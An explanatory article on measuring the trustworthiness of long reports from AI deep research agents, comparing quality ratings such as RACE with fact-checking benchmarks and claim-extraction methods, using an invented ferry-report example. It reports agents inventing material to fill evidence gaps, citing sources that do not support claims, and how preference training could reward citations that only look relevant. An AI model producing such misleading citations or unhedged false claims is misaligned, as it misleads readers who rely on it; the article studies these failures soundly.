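# Evaluating the trustworthiness of long-form generated text beyond subjective quality ratings

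## What trustworthiness means for a long report

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one in February 2025, and Google sells another. People use the reports for work in finance, law, science and policy, where a wrong figure can do real damage. Evaluating a report's trustworthiness means asking whether a reader would be right to rely on its claims. A report can be thorough, well organised and pleasant to read and still be unreliable, so trustworthiness has to be measured separately from those qualities.

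### What the agent produces

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the basic process. A user types a request, and the agent spends 5 to 30 minutes planning a search, opening pages, changing course when it finds something unexpected, and condensing what may be hundreds of online sources into one document. Such documents can be very long. Google's documentation page *Gemini Deep Research Agent* gives a limit of 65,536 output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for a short book.

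Citations are a large part of the appeal. Google's announcement of *Deep Research Max* promises "fully cited analyses", and OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that the links let users verify the information. Users still have to do that verification themselves, and OpenAI's training page *Deep research* (2025, updated September 2026) tells customers to review the underlying sources before they rely on a report.

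Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, model a deep research agent as a system that can search the web, fetch a page or stop. The fetched pages form an evidence pool D, and a language model f writes the report r from the user's question q and that pool, so r = f(q, D). A deep search agent uses the same three actions to find a specific fact, which an evaluator can check against an answer key. A report gives more room for error, because the model has to reconcile sources that disagree and fill every section the user asked for, including those for which the search found little. One typical result is what Yu and colleagues call "synthesis hallucination", in which the model fills a gap in the evidence with material from its training, and the invented sentence looks like those around it.

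There is no answer key for a report as a whole. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *DREAM* that two experts who take on the same question will write different reports that may be equally good. One might arrange a report on road pricing by city and the other by type of charge, and they would pick different studies. Marking either report against the other would penalise legitimate choices. A report used as the standard also goes out of date, so one that was perfect in January can be poor by December.

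Evaluators have mostly turned to rubrics instead. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring a report, such as whether it names the law that decides a legal question. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a large language model that either scores one report against the criteria or compares two reports and returns a preference.

According to Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, the usual criteria for evaluating reports fall under comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and none of these reliably measures trustworthiness. In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) found that agents attributed claims to the wrong sources while their rubric scores held steady. Telling judges to consider accuracy does not solve the problem. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues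 (2026) told their LLM judges to consider accuracy and the appropriate use of citations, but the judges could not open sources.

An evaluator without a model report can check claims, which are statements in a report that someone can check as true or false. Two reports on road pricing may share no structure, but if both say a scheme began in 2003, the same evidence shows whether they are right.

### Four properties that can come apart

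A claim is grounded if its sources support it. "Its sources" can mean either the sources the report cites or all the sources the agent had to work from. Yu and colleagues assess grounding against the whole evidence pool, but a reader who has only the report can test a claim only against the sources it cites. If the agent took a sentence correctly from a page but didn't cite the page, the sentence passes the first test and fails the second. Unless otherwise stated, groundedness below means support from the cited source.

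A claim is factually correct if it is true, whether or not its cited source supports it. Ben Avraham and colleagues distinguish this from "citation faithfulness", and one of their test questions shows why the distinction matters. In December 2025, the deadline for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to divest the app's American operations was January 23, 2026. If a report written that month gave an earlier deadline and cited an article from when that date applied, the claim would be grounded in its source but wrong. If the model instead produced the right date from memory and cited an article that never mentions a deadline, the claim would be correct but ungrounded.

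A claim is verifiable if a reader can check it with the sources and details that the report supplies. Even a true and well-supported claim may be nearly impossible to verify if the link leads to a private database, or if the report cites a 600-page filing without a page number. A sentence with no link can be easy to verify if it names the court, the case and the date of the ruling. A verifiable claim can also be false, but a reader who checks it will find out.

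The same gap appears with AI systems that run their own experiments and write up the results. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. The other systems' results may well be right, but they are much harder for outsiders to check.

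Calibration is the match between the confidence expressed in claims and how often such claims are true. It is a property of a group of claims, since a single claim is either true or false. A writer who says ten claims are "probably" true and is right about seven or eight has used the word well, and the two or three errors are not evidence against the writer.

Yuan and colleagues give the example of asking who first walked on the Moon. An overconfident model answers "Yuri Gagarin" without qualification. A better-calibrated model may give the same wrong name with low confidence, which encourages the user to look it up. A report can also hedge too much. If every sentence is true but contains "possibly", readers waste time on doubts the evidence does not warrant. Grounding does not prevent overconfidence, because a report can faithfully repeat unreliable sources without reservation. At the 2025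 launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

Most readers ultimately want a report to be factually correct. The other properties matter because nobody can establish the truth of every sentence in a document the length of a short book. A supporting source gives readers a provisional reason to believe a claim. Good calibration helps a reader with only an hour to spare choose which claims to check, and those claims must be verifiable for the checking to be of any use.

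### A ten-claim example

The table below sets out an invented report, written in late 2026, on the ferries of Eastmere, a fictional port. The report contains ten claims, C1 to C10.

| Claim | Text of the invented report | Citations | Does the cited source support it? | Is it true? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | The ferry service opened in 1998. | 1 | Yes | Yes | Flat |
| C2 | It runs three routes. | 1 | Yes | Yes | Flat |
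| C3 | It has five boats. | 1 | Yes | Yes | Flat |
| C4 | The city owns the operating company. | 1 | Yes | Yes | Flat |
| C5 | The ferries carried 2.1 million passengers in 2025. | 1 | Yes | Yes | Flat |
| C6 | A single ticket costs €3. | 1 | Yes | No | Flat |
| C7 | The newest boat runs on batteries. | 1 | No | Yes | Flat |
| C8 | The service made a profit in 2025. | 1 | No | No | Flat |
| C9 | Night sailings probably began in 2011. | 0 | No source cited | Yes | "Probably" |
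| C10 | Most passengers are probably commuters. | 0 | No source cited | No | "Probably" |

C6 cites a fare list from 2023, which does give €3, but the price has gone up since. C7 cites a history of the harbour that does not mention the boat. The source for C8 reports the company's revenue but not its costs, which were higher. Every link works and anyone can open it, so a reader can verify C1 to C5 in a few minutes. The reader would also find support for C6, but might not notice the date on the fare list. They would find that the sources for C7 and C8 don't support the claims, and would have to look elsewhere for the truth. The report gives no starting point for checking C9 and C10.

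The columns on support and truth are complete only because the example is invented. Anyone evaluating a real report starts with only the text and the links, and has to work out whether the claims are supported and true.

An evaluator has to choose which claims to check before scoring them. Weighting all ten rows equally makes the founding year as important as the ticket price, although a traveller will act on the price. The rows also depend on how the evaluator divides the text into claims. If the report had said "the newest of its five boats runs on batteries", the evaluator would have to decide whether that is one claim or two.

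The citation measures then use the support column. Citation recall is the share of claims that their own citations fully support, so the evaluator must decide whether to count C9 and C10, which cite nothing. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, so it covers only the citations in C1 to C8. Neither measure takes into account whether a claim is true, so C6 counts as a success and C7 as a failure.

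Factual precision reverses those two verdicts. It is the share of checked claims that independent evidence supports, regardless of what the report cites. It is hard to measure when the available evidence cannot settle a claim. For example, the old timetable that would confirm C9 may not be online.

Calibration uses the wording column. An evaluator has to decide how much confidence a flat statement expresses and how much "probably" expresses, then compare each level with how often the claims worded that way are true. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the comparison in one number. Finally, meta-evaluation tests the evaluation method itself, usually by comparing its verdicts with human ones. People may disagree about the table, since a generous reader could take the revenue figures as support for C8.

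### Trust and trustworthiness

Nothing in the table depends on how a reader feels about the report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and considers trust well-grounded only when its object is trustworthy. The entry deals mainly with trust between people, which involves willingness as well as competence. A report has no will, so only competence carries over, and many philosophers would say that we merely rely on a report, as we do on an alarm clock. *LLM or Human?*, a 2026 study of how people perceive research summaries, applies this distinction to AI by separating trust (an attitude) from reliance (a behaviour) and trustworthiness (the quality of the system). For example, someone who distrusts a report may still use its figures in a memo because of a tight deadline.

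Trust can also be reasonable but misplaced. A reader who checks C1 to C5 and finds them all correct has good grounds for accepting C6, but the ticket price in C6 is wrong.

Readers' trust in a text can change even when its trustworthiness does not. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a sample of 4,927 people representative of American adults. On average, reference links raised trust as much when they were broken or made up as when they were valid. When the results were broken down by topic, the gain was significant for three of the nine questions. Colouring the text to show the model's confidence lowered trust, even when the colours marked high-confidence passages as well as doubtful ones. People who trusted the answers more also spent less time evaluating them.

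*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and received answers of at most three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were random, taken from other people's questions. Participants gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, but five citations did not earn higher ratings than one. They rated answers with random citations below those with valid ones, but inspected the citations, by moving the mouse over them, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Both experiments used short answers. Readers of a long report with a hundred links presumably check a smaller share of them, though neither experiment tested this.

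Readers who know the field may judge citations better than general users do. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed which of two AI answers users preferred, and found that they favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions and clearly preferred those with correctly attributed citations. Hou and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found that the researchers leaned towards answers with more varied sources but fewer citations overall. The researchers' expertise may explain part of the difference between the two studies, and so may their access to the cited sources.

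A developer who wanted to maximise trust could therefore do so easily. In the Eastmere report, they could attach any link to C10 and delete "probably", which would leave a false claim with a useless citation and no warning. Even work on trustworthiness sometimes confuses it with trust. Yuan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their agent, which attaches confidence scores to its claims, significantly increases user trust, but their experiments measure accuracy, calibration and report quality, and they did not ask users. If Li and Aral's result carries over to long reports, showing readers those scores could instead make them trust the reports less.

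## What quality ratings measure and what they miss

Most benchmarks for deep research agents give each report a quality score. RACE is one of the best documented of these scores. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the formulas and prompts for RACE, along with 100 research tasks. Specialists in 22 fields wrote the tasks, half in Chinese and half in English.

### How RACE scores a report

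Before scoring a text, RACE uses a language model to delete every link, footnote and reference list, because long or complicated citation formats can distort the judge's scores. This makes a carefully sourced sentence look the same to the judge as an unsourced one.

The judge, which was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original study, next reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among four dimensions. Comprehensiveness concerns whether the report covers the important areas, and insight how deeply it analyses causes, effects and trends. Instruction-following means keeping to the topic and answering the question. Readability takes in both structure and prose. The judge makes this allocation T times and RACE averages the results, so the weight of dimension d is

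W_d = (w_d1 + w_d2 + … + w_dT) / T

One example in the judge's instructions is a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. Insight gets a weight of 0.35, because the value of such a study lies in its judgment of feasibility. Comprehensiveness gets 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15.

The judge then writes criteria for each dimension, with weights that again add up to 1. For a report on how remote work affects commercial property in American cities, one comprehensiveness criterion is whether the report covers offices, shops and industrial buildings, with data on vacancies and rents (weight 0.20). Another is whether it examines differences between cities (0.15). These criteria name topics but contain none of the figures that the report should get right, such as the vacancy rate in Chicago.

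Finally, the judge reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because the judge tended to give uniformly high marks when it saw one report at a time. They took the references from Google's own deep research agent in April 2025. If S is a report's weighted total, its final score is

S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

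A report that equals its reference gets 0.5, usually written as 50.

The Eastmere report might do as follows. The marks are invented, like the report.

| Dimension | Weight | Eastmere report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.2 | 5 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The final score is 7 / (7 + 8), or 46.7. Suppose someone corrects the three false claims. The new version gives the current fare, reports a loss for 2025 and no longer describes most passengers as commuters. It covers the same topics in the same depth and reads just as well, so a judge who knows nothing about Eastmere has no reason to change any marks, and the corrected report also gets 46.7.

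A system's quality score may not reflect how accurately it cites sources. Du and colleagues also measured citation accuracy, the share of cited statements that the linked pages supported. Grok Deeper Search and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had almost identical RACE scores (40.24 and 40.22), but their citation accuracy was 84% and 39%. Among the four dedicated deep research agents, the two with the highest RACE scores, from Google and OpenAI, had the lowest citation accuracy (81% and 78%).

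Google's agent came first on RACE with 48.88, less than two points ahead of OpenAI's. A judge from Google compared the competitors' reports with references that an earlier run of Google's agent had written, which may have helped that agent.

The formula also makes differences look smaller. A report with 10% fewer points than its reference scores 47.4, which is only 5% below 50. Comparisons between a fall in RACE and a fall in another score have to allow for this.

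### Why the judge needs to search

A criterion such as "gives the ticket price" involves two questions: whether the report states a price, and whether that price is right. The judge can answer the first by reading the report, but it can answer the second only from what it learned in training. That may be enough for famous, settled facts, and a good judge would probably mark down a report that said Yuri Gagarin went to the Moon. But it won't be enough to check a fare that went up last spring or the accounts of a small ferry company. People use deep research agents largely for such recent or obscure facts, since they could get the famous ones from an ordinary chatbot.

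The reference report doesn't solve the problem. If the two reports give different fares, the judge can't tell which is correct, and an old reference may well be the wrong one. Without the citations, the judge also can't see the most helpful clue in the Eastmere report, which is that the fare list dates from 2023.

The agent can search but its evaluator can't, which Ben Avraham and colleagues call a capability mismatch. Their method, DREAM, gives the evaluator a search tool and works in two phases. In the first, an evaluation agent researches the user's question without seeing any report, then writes two sets of tests. The first set contains yes-or-no questions about facts that a good report should include, and produces a score called key-information coverage. The second contains harder questions about the report's reasoning, each with a plan for what to extract from the report, what to look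 up elsewhere and how to compare the two.

In the second phase, DREAM uses the simplest evaluator that can do each job. An ordinary language model goes through the yes-or-no list without searching, because the questions already contain the facts. An agent with search tools carries out the reasoning plans. It starts from 10 points and deducts points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence. Other procedures score the writing, the truth of the claims, the citations and the reputation of the cited websites.

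Search seems to improve the tests themselves by making their questions easier to check. Ben Avraham and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 1, how easily someone could verify the answers to test questions from three sources: a language model in a single step, an agent without search, and the full agent with search. Coverage questions scored 0.73, 0.75 and 0.91 respectively, and reasoning questions scored 0.51, 0.67 and 0.80. The full method takes more time and computation, and it depends on what the search service returns.

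### Outdated facts and planted flaws

To test whether evaluators notice old information, Ben Avraham and colleagues picked 20 questions whose answers had changed recently and had an open-source research agent write three reports on each. One report used information up to December 2025. For the other two, they told the agent to stop at January 1, 2025 or January 1, 2024, and removed later pages from its search results. These are the average scores:

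| Information up to | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight | DREAM coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 50.02 | 50.54 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 50.04 | 48.78 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | 44.81 | 41.68 | 22.34 |

RACE scored reports that were almost a year out of date as highly for comprehensiveness as current ones. On a question about the current pope, a report with information only up to January 2025 could not mention that Pope Francis died that April, yet it scored higher than the up-to-date report (53.80 against 48.29). The report from a year earlier scored higher still, at 55.75. DREAM's coverage score for this question fell from 64 to 0.

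With only 20 questions, one unusual result can move an average. On the question about the American strategic bitcoin reserve, the January 2025 report scored 79.21 for comprehensiveness on RACE and the current one scored 48.34. Without that question, the average for the January 2025 reports falls from 50.1 to 48.5, a small drop in the right direction. It is safer to count the questions on which the older report scored higher. This happened on 10 of the 20 questions for RACE comprehensiveness, as expected by chance, and on two for DREAM's coverage score.

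DREAM's drop was partly inevitable because its agent wrote the questions from the facts of December 2025, and reports that lacked those facts were bound to fail. For the question on TikTok's sale, at least seven of the 14 items concern events after January 1, 2025, such as the company's brief shutdown later that month and a deal that ByteDance signed in December. The January 2025 report scored 50. The experiment therefore can't show that 35 points is the right size for the drop. RACE's flat scores don't depend on DREAM's questions, though. Its criteria for the TikTok report included giving the initial deadline and explaining any possible extensions, and an old report can do both at length.

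The researchers chose the 20 questions because the answers were likely to change, so the result also doesn't show how often outdated facts would matter in an ordinary set of requests.

The second experiment concerned reasoning. Ben Avraham and colleagues used 10 questions, including how a 10% price cut would affect next month's sales and how a heatwave would affect demand for ice cream. For each question, they produced a sound report and a flawed one from the same source material. The flawed reports read just as smoothly but contained circular arguments, false equivalences, unsupported causal claims and selective evidence. Their RACE scores were about 9% lower on average, and several flawed reports outscored their sound counterparts. Their DREAM reasoning scores were about 40% lower.

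Part of that gap arises because RACE's scale compresses differences and DREAM's does not. If the 9% refers to RACE's final score, and the sound reports were about level with their references, the flawed ones lost roughly 17% of their underlying points. DREAM's instructions also include deducting points for unsupported inferences, one of the flaws the researchers planted. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the inventors of one method ran the comparison. But the reversals are hard to dismiss, because a score that measured reasoning should rarely be higher for the circular version.

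Ben Avraham and colleagues used DREAM to score three open-source agents on several qualities separately, and found a weakness that a single quality rating would hide. An agent from the Smolagents project scored highest of the three for writing, coverage and reasoning, with 76 out of 100 for coverage. But it scored under 5 for citing its claims and citing them correctly, mainly because it rarely cited a source at all.

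### What human raters reward

Human raters can open the links, so they might notice problems that RACE's judge can't, but early evidence suggested that their ratings don't reward precise citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) compared four search products and found that those with more precise citations tended to get lower usefulness ratings, with a correlation of −0.96. With only four products, a single unusual one could account for much of that correlation, and all four have since changed or closed.

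*Search Arena* has much more data, with over 12,000 votes. Its coefficients come from a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how each difference between two answers changes the odds that one of them wins. The coefficient for supporting citations is 0.29, so in an otherwise even contest, a one-unit advantage on the study's normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Irrelevant citations have nearly the same effect, with a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

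These three figures come from about 800 conversations, in which a language model labelled each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Many of the irrelevant citations would be hard for a voter to spot. The researchers found that some linked to pages on related topics, and others accompanied claims that went slightly further than the cited page. They stress that the analysis is correlational. People may have liked the answers with irrelevant citations for some other reason, such as length, which had a larger coefficient (0.334) than either kind of citation.

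Hou and colleagues found that *SciArena* voters preferred fewer citations, which seems to contradict this, but the two studies count different things. *Search Arena* counted the sources an answer cited, while Hou and colleagues separated the total number of citations from their variety. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in variety raised it by 1.8 points. When variety is held fixed, additional citations are mostly repeats. Readers in both studies may have liked seeing several different sources and disliked seeing the same one repeatedly.

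Experts do notice some faults. Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 comparisons from a second dataset, ResearchQA, whose answers end with a reference list. Some citation numbers in the text had no entry in the list, and some entries were never cited in the text. When these mismatches increased by one standard deviation, annotators who held or were studying for PhDs were 10.1 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. Readers can see such mismatches on the page, but they have to open a source to find out that it doesn't support a claim.

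Language models that judged the same answers without access to the sources had no comparable reaction to mismatches, but they did react to how the references looked. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each pair and left its text unchanged. When they inserted wrong years or scrambled the words in titles, four LLM judges became less likely to prefer the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. When they swapped the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, the judges' preference fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Swapped links would hinder a reader trying to check a claim far more than a wrong year would. Future dates, which are obviously impossible, also reduced the judges' preference less than incorrect past dates did.

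Participants in the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues penalised random citations. The abstract states that citations increased trust even when they were random, which makes their effect sound better than the results do. The results section directly compares random citations with no citations only for answers where the participant had looked at a citation. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

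Random citations in this experiment were also much easier to recognise than the irrelevant ones in *Search Arena*. They came from other people's questions, so someone who asked about the Moon might get a link about mortgages. The "valid" citations were the top Google results for an answer the chatbot had already written, and nobody checked whether they supported it, so the experiment compared on-topic links with off-topic ones. Each participant saw only one kind of citation, so one absurd link could have lowered their ratings for the rest of the session. This would explain why random citations reduced average trust even though people rarely inspected them.

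Li and Aral found that broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones, which fits the same pattern, since an invented link can look plausible until someone clicks on it. Together, the studies suggest that people penalise the citation faults they can see and mostly miss those that take reading to discover. This explanation is inferred from experiments with different tasks and participants, and no single study has tested it.

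The question matters beyond leaderboards because, as Hou and colleagues point out, developers also use preference votes to train models. A model can pick up a habit from this data whether or not the habit caused the votes. If voters reward citations that only look relevant, training on their votes could teach a model to produce more such citations.

### Writing the facts into the rubric

Rubrics can avoid much of this problem if an expert writes the right answers into the criteria. RACE's criteria are vague because a language model writes them without looking anything up. If an expert instead writes "states that a single ticket costs €3.50", the judge only has to find that price in the report, without a search tool or any knowledge of ferries.

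For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write more than 2,500 items of this more specific kind, covering factual grounding, soundness of reasoning and clarity. Even the leading agents from Google and OpenAI satisfied less than 68% of them on average, mainly because they missed context that the request implied or reasoned poorly about what they had found. Rubrics can evidently expose weaknesses in reports that look polished, but they take a lot of human work. The project took over 2,800 hours, more than an hour per item.

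Perplexity's benchmark *DRACO* (2026) goes further in penalising errors. Its 100 tasks are based on real requests to the company's research agent, and 26 specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the rubrics. A typical task has about 39 criteria, of which 20.5 concern factual accuracy. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Meeting a positive criterion adds its weight to the score, and meeting a negative one, such as making a particular false claim, subtracts points. The penalties are usually between 10 and 25 points but can reach 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. The final score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights, limited to between 0 and 100%.

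Suppose an expert wrote four such criteria for the Eastmere report:

| Criterion | Weight | Original report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the service has five boats | +5 | Met | Met |
| States that it carried 2.1 million passengers in 2025 | +5 | Met | Met |
| States that a single ticket costs €3.50 | +10 | Unmet | Met |
| Claims that the service made a profit in 2025 | −10 | Met | Unmet |
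| Score | | 0% | 100% |

The original report earns 10 points for the boats and passengers but loses 10 for the false profit. RACE gave the two versions the same score, whereas this rubric puts them at opposite ends of the scale. The defence is therefore right that rubrics can measure accuracy to some extent.

The published results show the same separation. In *DRACO*, the best system scored 90.3% on presentation but only 67.9% on factual accuracy and 64.6% on citations. Google's agent scored 87.1% on presentation and 54.9% on facts. Perplexity's own system came first overall, which calls for some caution because the company chose the tasks and ran the tests. However, the tasks were based on requests where its users had been unhappy with an answer, and the designers sent a rubric back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it, so the choice of tasks didn't simply favour its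 system.

What a rubric catches still depends on what its writers anticipated. Negative criteria can penalise falsehoods, but *DRACO* averages only 0.4 of them per task for factual accuracy, against 20.1 positive ones. A report therefore loses points mostly for omitting expected facts, and an unexpected falsehood usually goes unpenalised. In the Eastmere rubric, no criterion covers who the passengers are, so replacing "most passengers are probably commuters" with a confident falsehood would not change the report's score.

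Experts also differ in which points they think of. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *RubricAtlas*. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. For each type, they identified recurring analytical questions, such as what advantage a company has over named competitors and whether that advantage can last. They then broke each question into checkpoints that a judge can mark as met or unmet.

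In the median type, a single expert report covered only 54% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues scored agents only on the questions that one source report supported, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points. The ranking of the agents also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.60 with the full set of questions, where 1 would mean the same order. An evaluator who uses one expert's report as the standard is therefore partly measuring whether the agent covers the topics that expert chose to cover.

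Pooling many experts makes the list of questions fairer, and the resulting score responds to edits as it should. When Wang and colleagues deleted relevant passages from a report, its scores on the affected questions fell, and padding brought no detectable gain. But by design, their completeness score does not measure whether facts and inferences are correct, and the judges have no web access. A report that compared an oil company with three named rivals could pass the checkpoints for that comparison with invented figures. The rubric does contain 2,520 negative criteria, but these cover inadequate substitutes for an analysis, such as an industry average where the question requires named competitors. Wang and colleagues score the validity of arguments separately, but treat those results only as a diagnostic because their two judges agreed too little.

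Facts in a rubric go out of date, as they do in a reference report. If Eastmere raises its fare again, a correct report will fail the item that requires €3.50, and an outdated one will pass. *DRACO* acknowledges that its benchmark is static, although the supply of new tasks could be automated. DREAM avoids the problem by writing new questions from current sources, but it relies on a model to choose the right facts.

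Both approaches check for what a report should contain, which can leave much of what it does contain unchecked. In tests by Du and colleagues, the average report from Google's agent had 111 cited statements that the linked pages supported, plus others that the pages didn't support. A list of 20 expected facts would miss most of those statements, and nobody could list every mistake an agent might make. To find unexpected errors, an evaluator has to start with the sentences in the report.

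## Choosing and splitting the claims to check

A real report has headings, paragraphs, a summary that repeats the main findings, and sentences that make three or four assertions at once. Before checking anything, an evaluator has to turn the report into a list of claims, and usually gives this job to a language model. The model selects the sentences that state facts, splits them into separate claims, restores the context each claim needs and removes duplicates. Different choices in these steps can give the same report a different score.

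### From a sentence to a list

Many sentences contain nothing to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a project on checking the claims in deep research reports, lists the common types: headings and signposts, plans for the future, research questions, opinions, reference lists, and speculation about what a technology might achieve. A tentative claim such as "Night sailings probably began in 2011" can still be checked, because the sailings either began that year or didn't. If the model treated "probably" as a sign of speculation, it would delete C9 and C10, the only claims on the Eastmere list that the report states with uncertainty.

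Suppose the Eastmere report had put three of its claims into one sentence:

> The newest of its five boats runs on batteries, which probably helped it make a profit in 2025.

The sentence states facts, so the evaluator keeps it. Splitting it gives four claims:

- It has five boats.
- The newest boat runs on batteries.
- It made a profit in 2025.
- Running the newest boat on batteries probably helped it make a profit in 2025.

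Nobody could look up these claims, because "it" might be any company. The evaluator uses the earlier sentences to replace "it" with "the Eastmere ferry service". If the report's summary also mentions the five boats, the evaluator merges the two entries but notes both places, since they may cite different sources.

The causal claim is the easiest one to lose, because no single phrase in the sentence states it. Suppose the service did make a profit, but only because of a city grant. Without the causal claim, the list would contain three true statements, and the sentence would get a perfect score even though its main point was wrong. Losing a qualifier also causes errors. If "in 2025" is left out, an article about any profitable year will seem to support the claim. Leaving out "probably" turns a guess into an assertion, which distorts any later measurement of calibration.

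### How the extraction rules developed

Most current methods follow a pattern set by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) in *FActScore*. They asked language models to write biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the lists. Other annotators then marked each fact as irrelevant, supported by Wikipedia or not supported. The FActScore is the share of facts marked as supported, with every fact weighted equally.

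They argued for such small units because sentences are often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. Biographies suited the method because they consist mostly of specific, objective statements, so there was little to filter out. But the extraction step left pronouns in place, producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game."

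In 2024, Wei and colleagues adapted FActScore to other subjects and called the result SAFE. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE uses a model to split the text with FActScore's instructions, rewrite each claim to replace vague references, and decide whether the claim is relevant enough to check. Song and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, found that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims with GPT-4, that its relevance step discarded some claims that deserved checking, and that its splitting step produced trivia such as "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place".

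Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only "verifiable claims", which someone could check against a reliable source, whether or not the text supplies one. Each claim describes a single event or state, along with the details of time and place needed to identify it. For example, VeriScore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim, while a stricter method would split it into three. The model is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. In tests, it found about two claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in short stories.

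Some sentences can't be split into separate claims without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues cite the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. If this sentence is split, the pieces no longer state what the precedent was. Deep research reports contain many such sentences because users ask for analysis as well as facts.

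Song and colleagues had three people compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, they were choosing the list with the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. The researchers had also left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money, so the result shows that VeriScore's extraction beats SAFE's first two steps, but not necessarily the complete method.

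*VeriFastScore* (2025) based a faster method on VeriScore because VeriScore worked across more subjects than earlier methods, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure of factual quality.

### How accurate the extraction is

Recent models rarely misrepresent the text they split. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract claims from answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers then compared 410 of the claims with the 15 answers they came from. They judged 409 to be faithful, meaning that the answer made the claim, and found only three claims that the model had missed. Thirteen of the faithful claims made no sense without the surrounding text.

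These results are excellent, but the answers were short, at about 27 claims each. In a long report, the text that explains a phrase like "the second scheme" may be ten pages earlier. The audit also didn't count trivial or repeated claims, so a list padded with claims like "2025 is a year" could have passed.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, did look for repetition. They trained a small model to process each sentence in four steps. The model finds the checkable part, rewrites it to stand alone, names any relationship it contains, such as cause, time or comparison, and then splits the sentence while keeping those relationships intact. This order is meant to avoid losing claims like the one about batteries and profit.

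To test the method, they split 25 answers into claims four ways, using their own model, a much larger model with the same instructions, FActScore's instructions and VeriScore's. Three of the co-authors rated the results, 429 sentences in all, without knowing which method produced which claims. They judged whether the claims were checkable, faithful, clear, complete and free of repetition, and all three agreed on 74% to 93% of the ratings, depending on the quality. The paper gives the results only as a chart. The new method did well on all five qualities and beat the larger model on most. FActScore's instructions captured the facts as completely as the new method did, but scored close to zero for avoiding repetition.

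The blinding can't have been perfect, since an expert would probably recognise a list that includes "July is a month". The comparison also put FActScore at a disadvantage, because a small model followed its instructions without the human corrections that Min and colleagues used. Even so, the examples show how extraction errors can count against a report. One source sentence correctly named Harrison Ford's parents, a former radio actress and an advertising executive. Extraction with VeriScore's instructions produced a claim that the actress was his father, and the automatic checker then rejected the true sentence.

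Magomere and colleagues also measured how often an automatic checker reached the right verdict using each method's claims. The figures below are averages over six test sets. Balanced accuracy averages the checker's accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Extraction method | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 64.3% |
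| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.4% |
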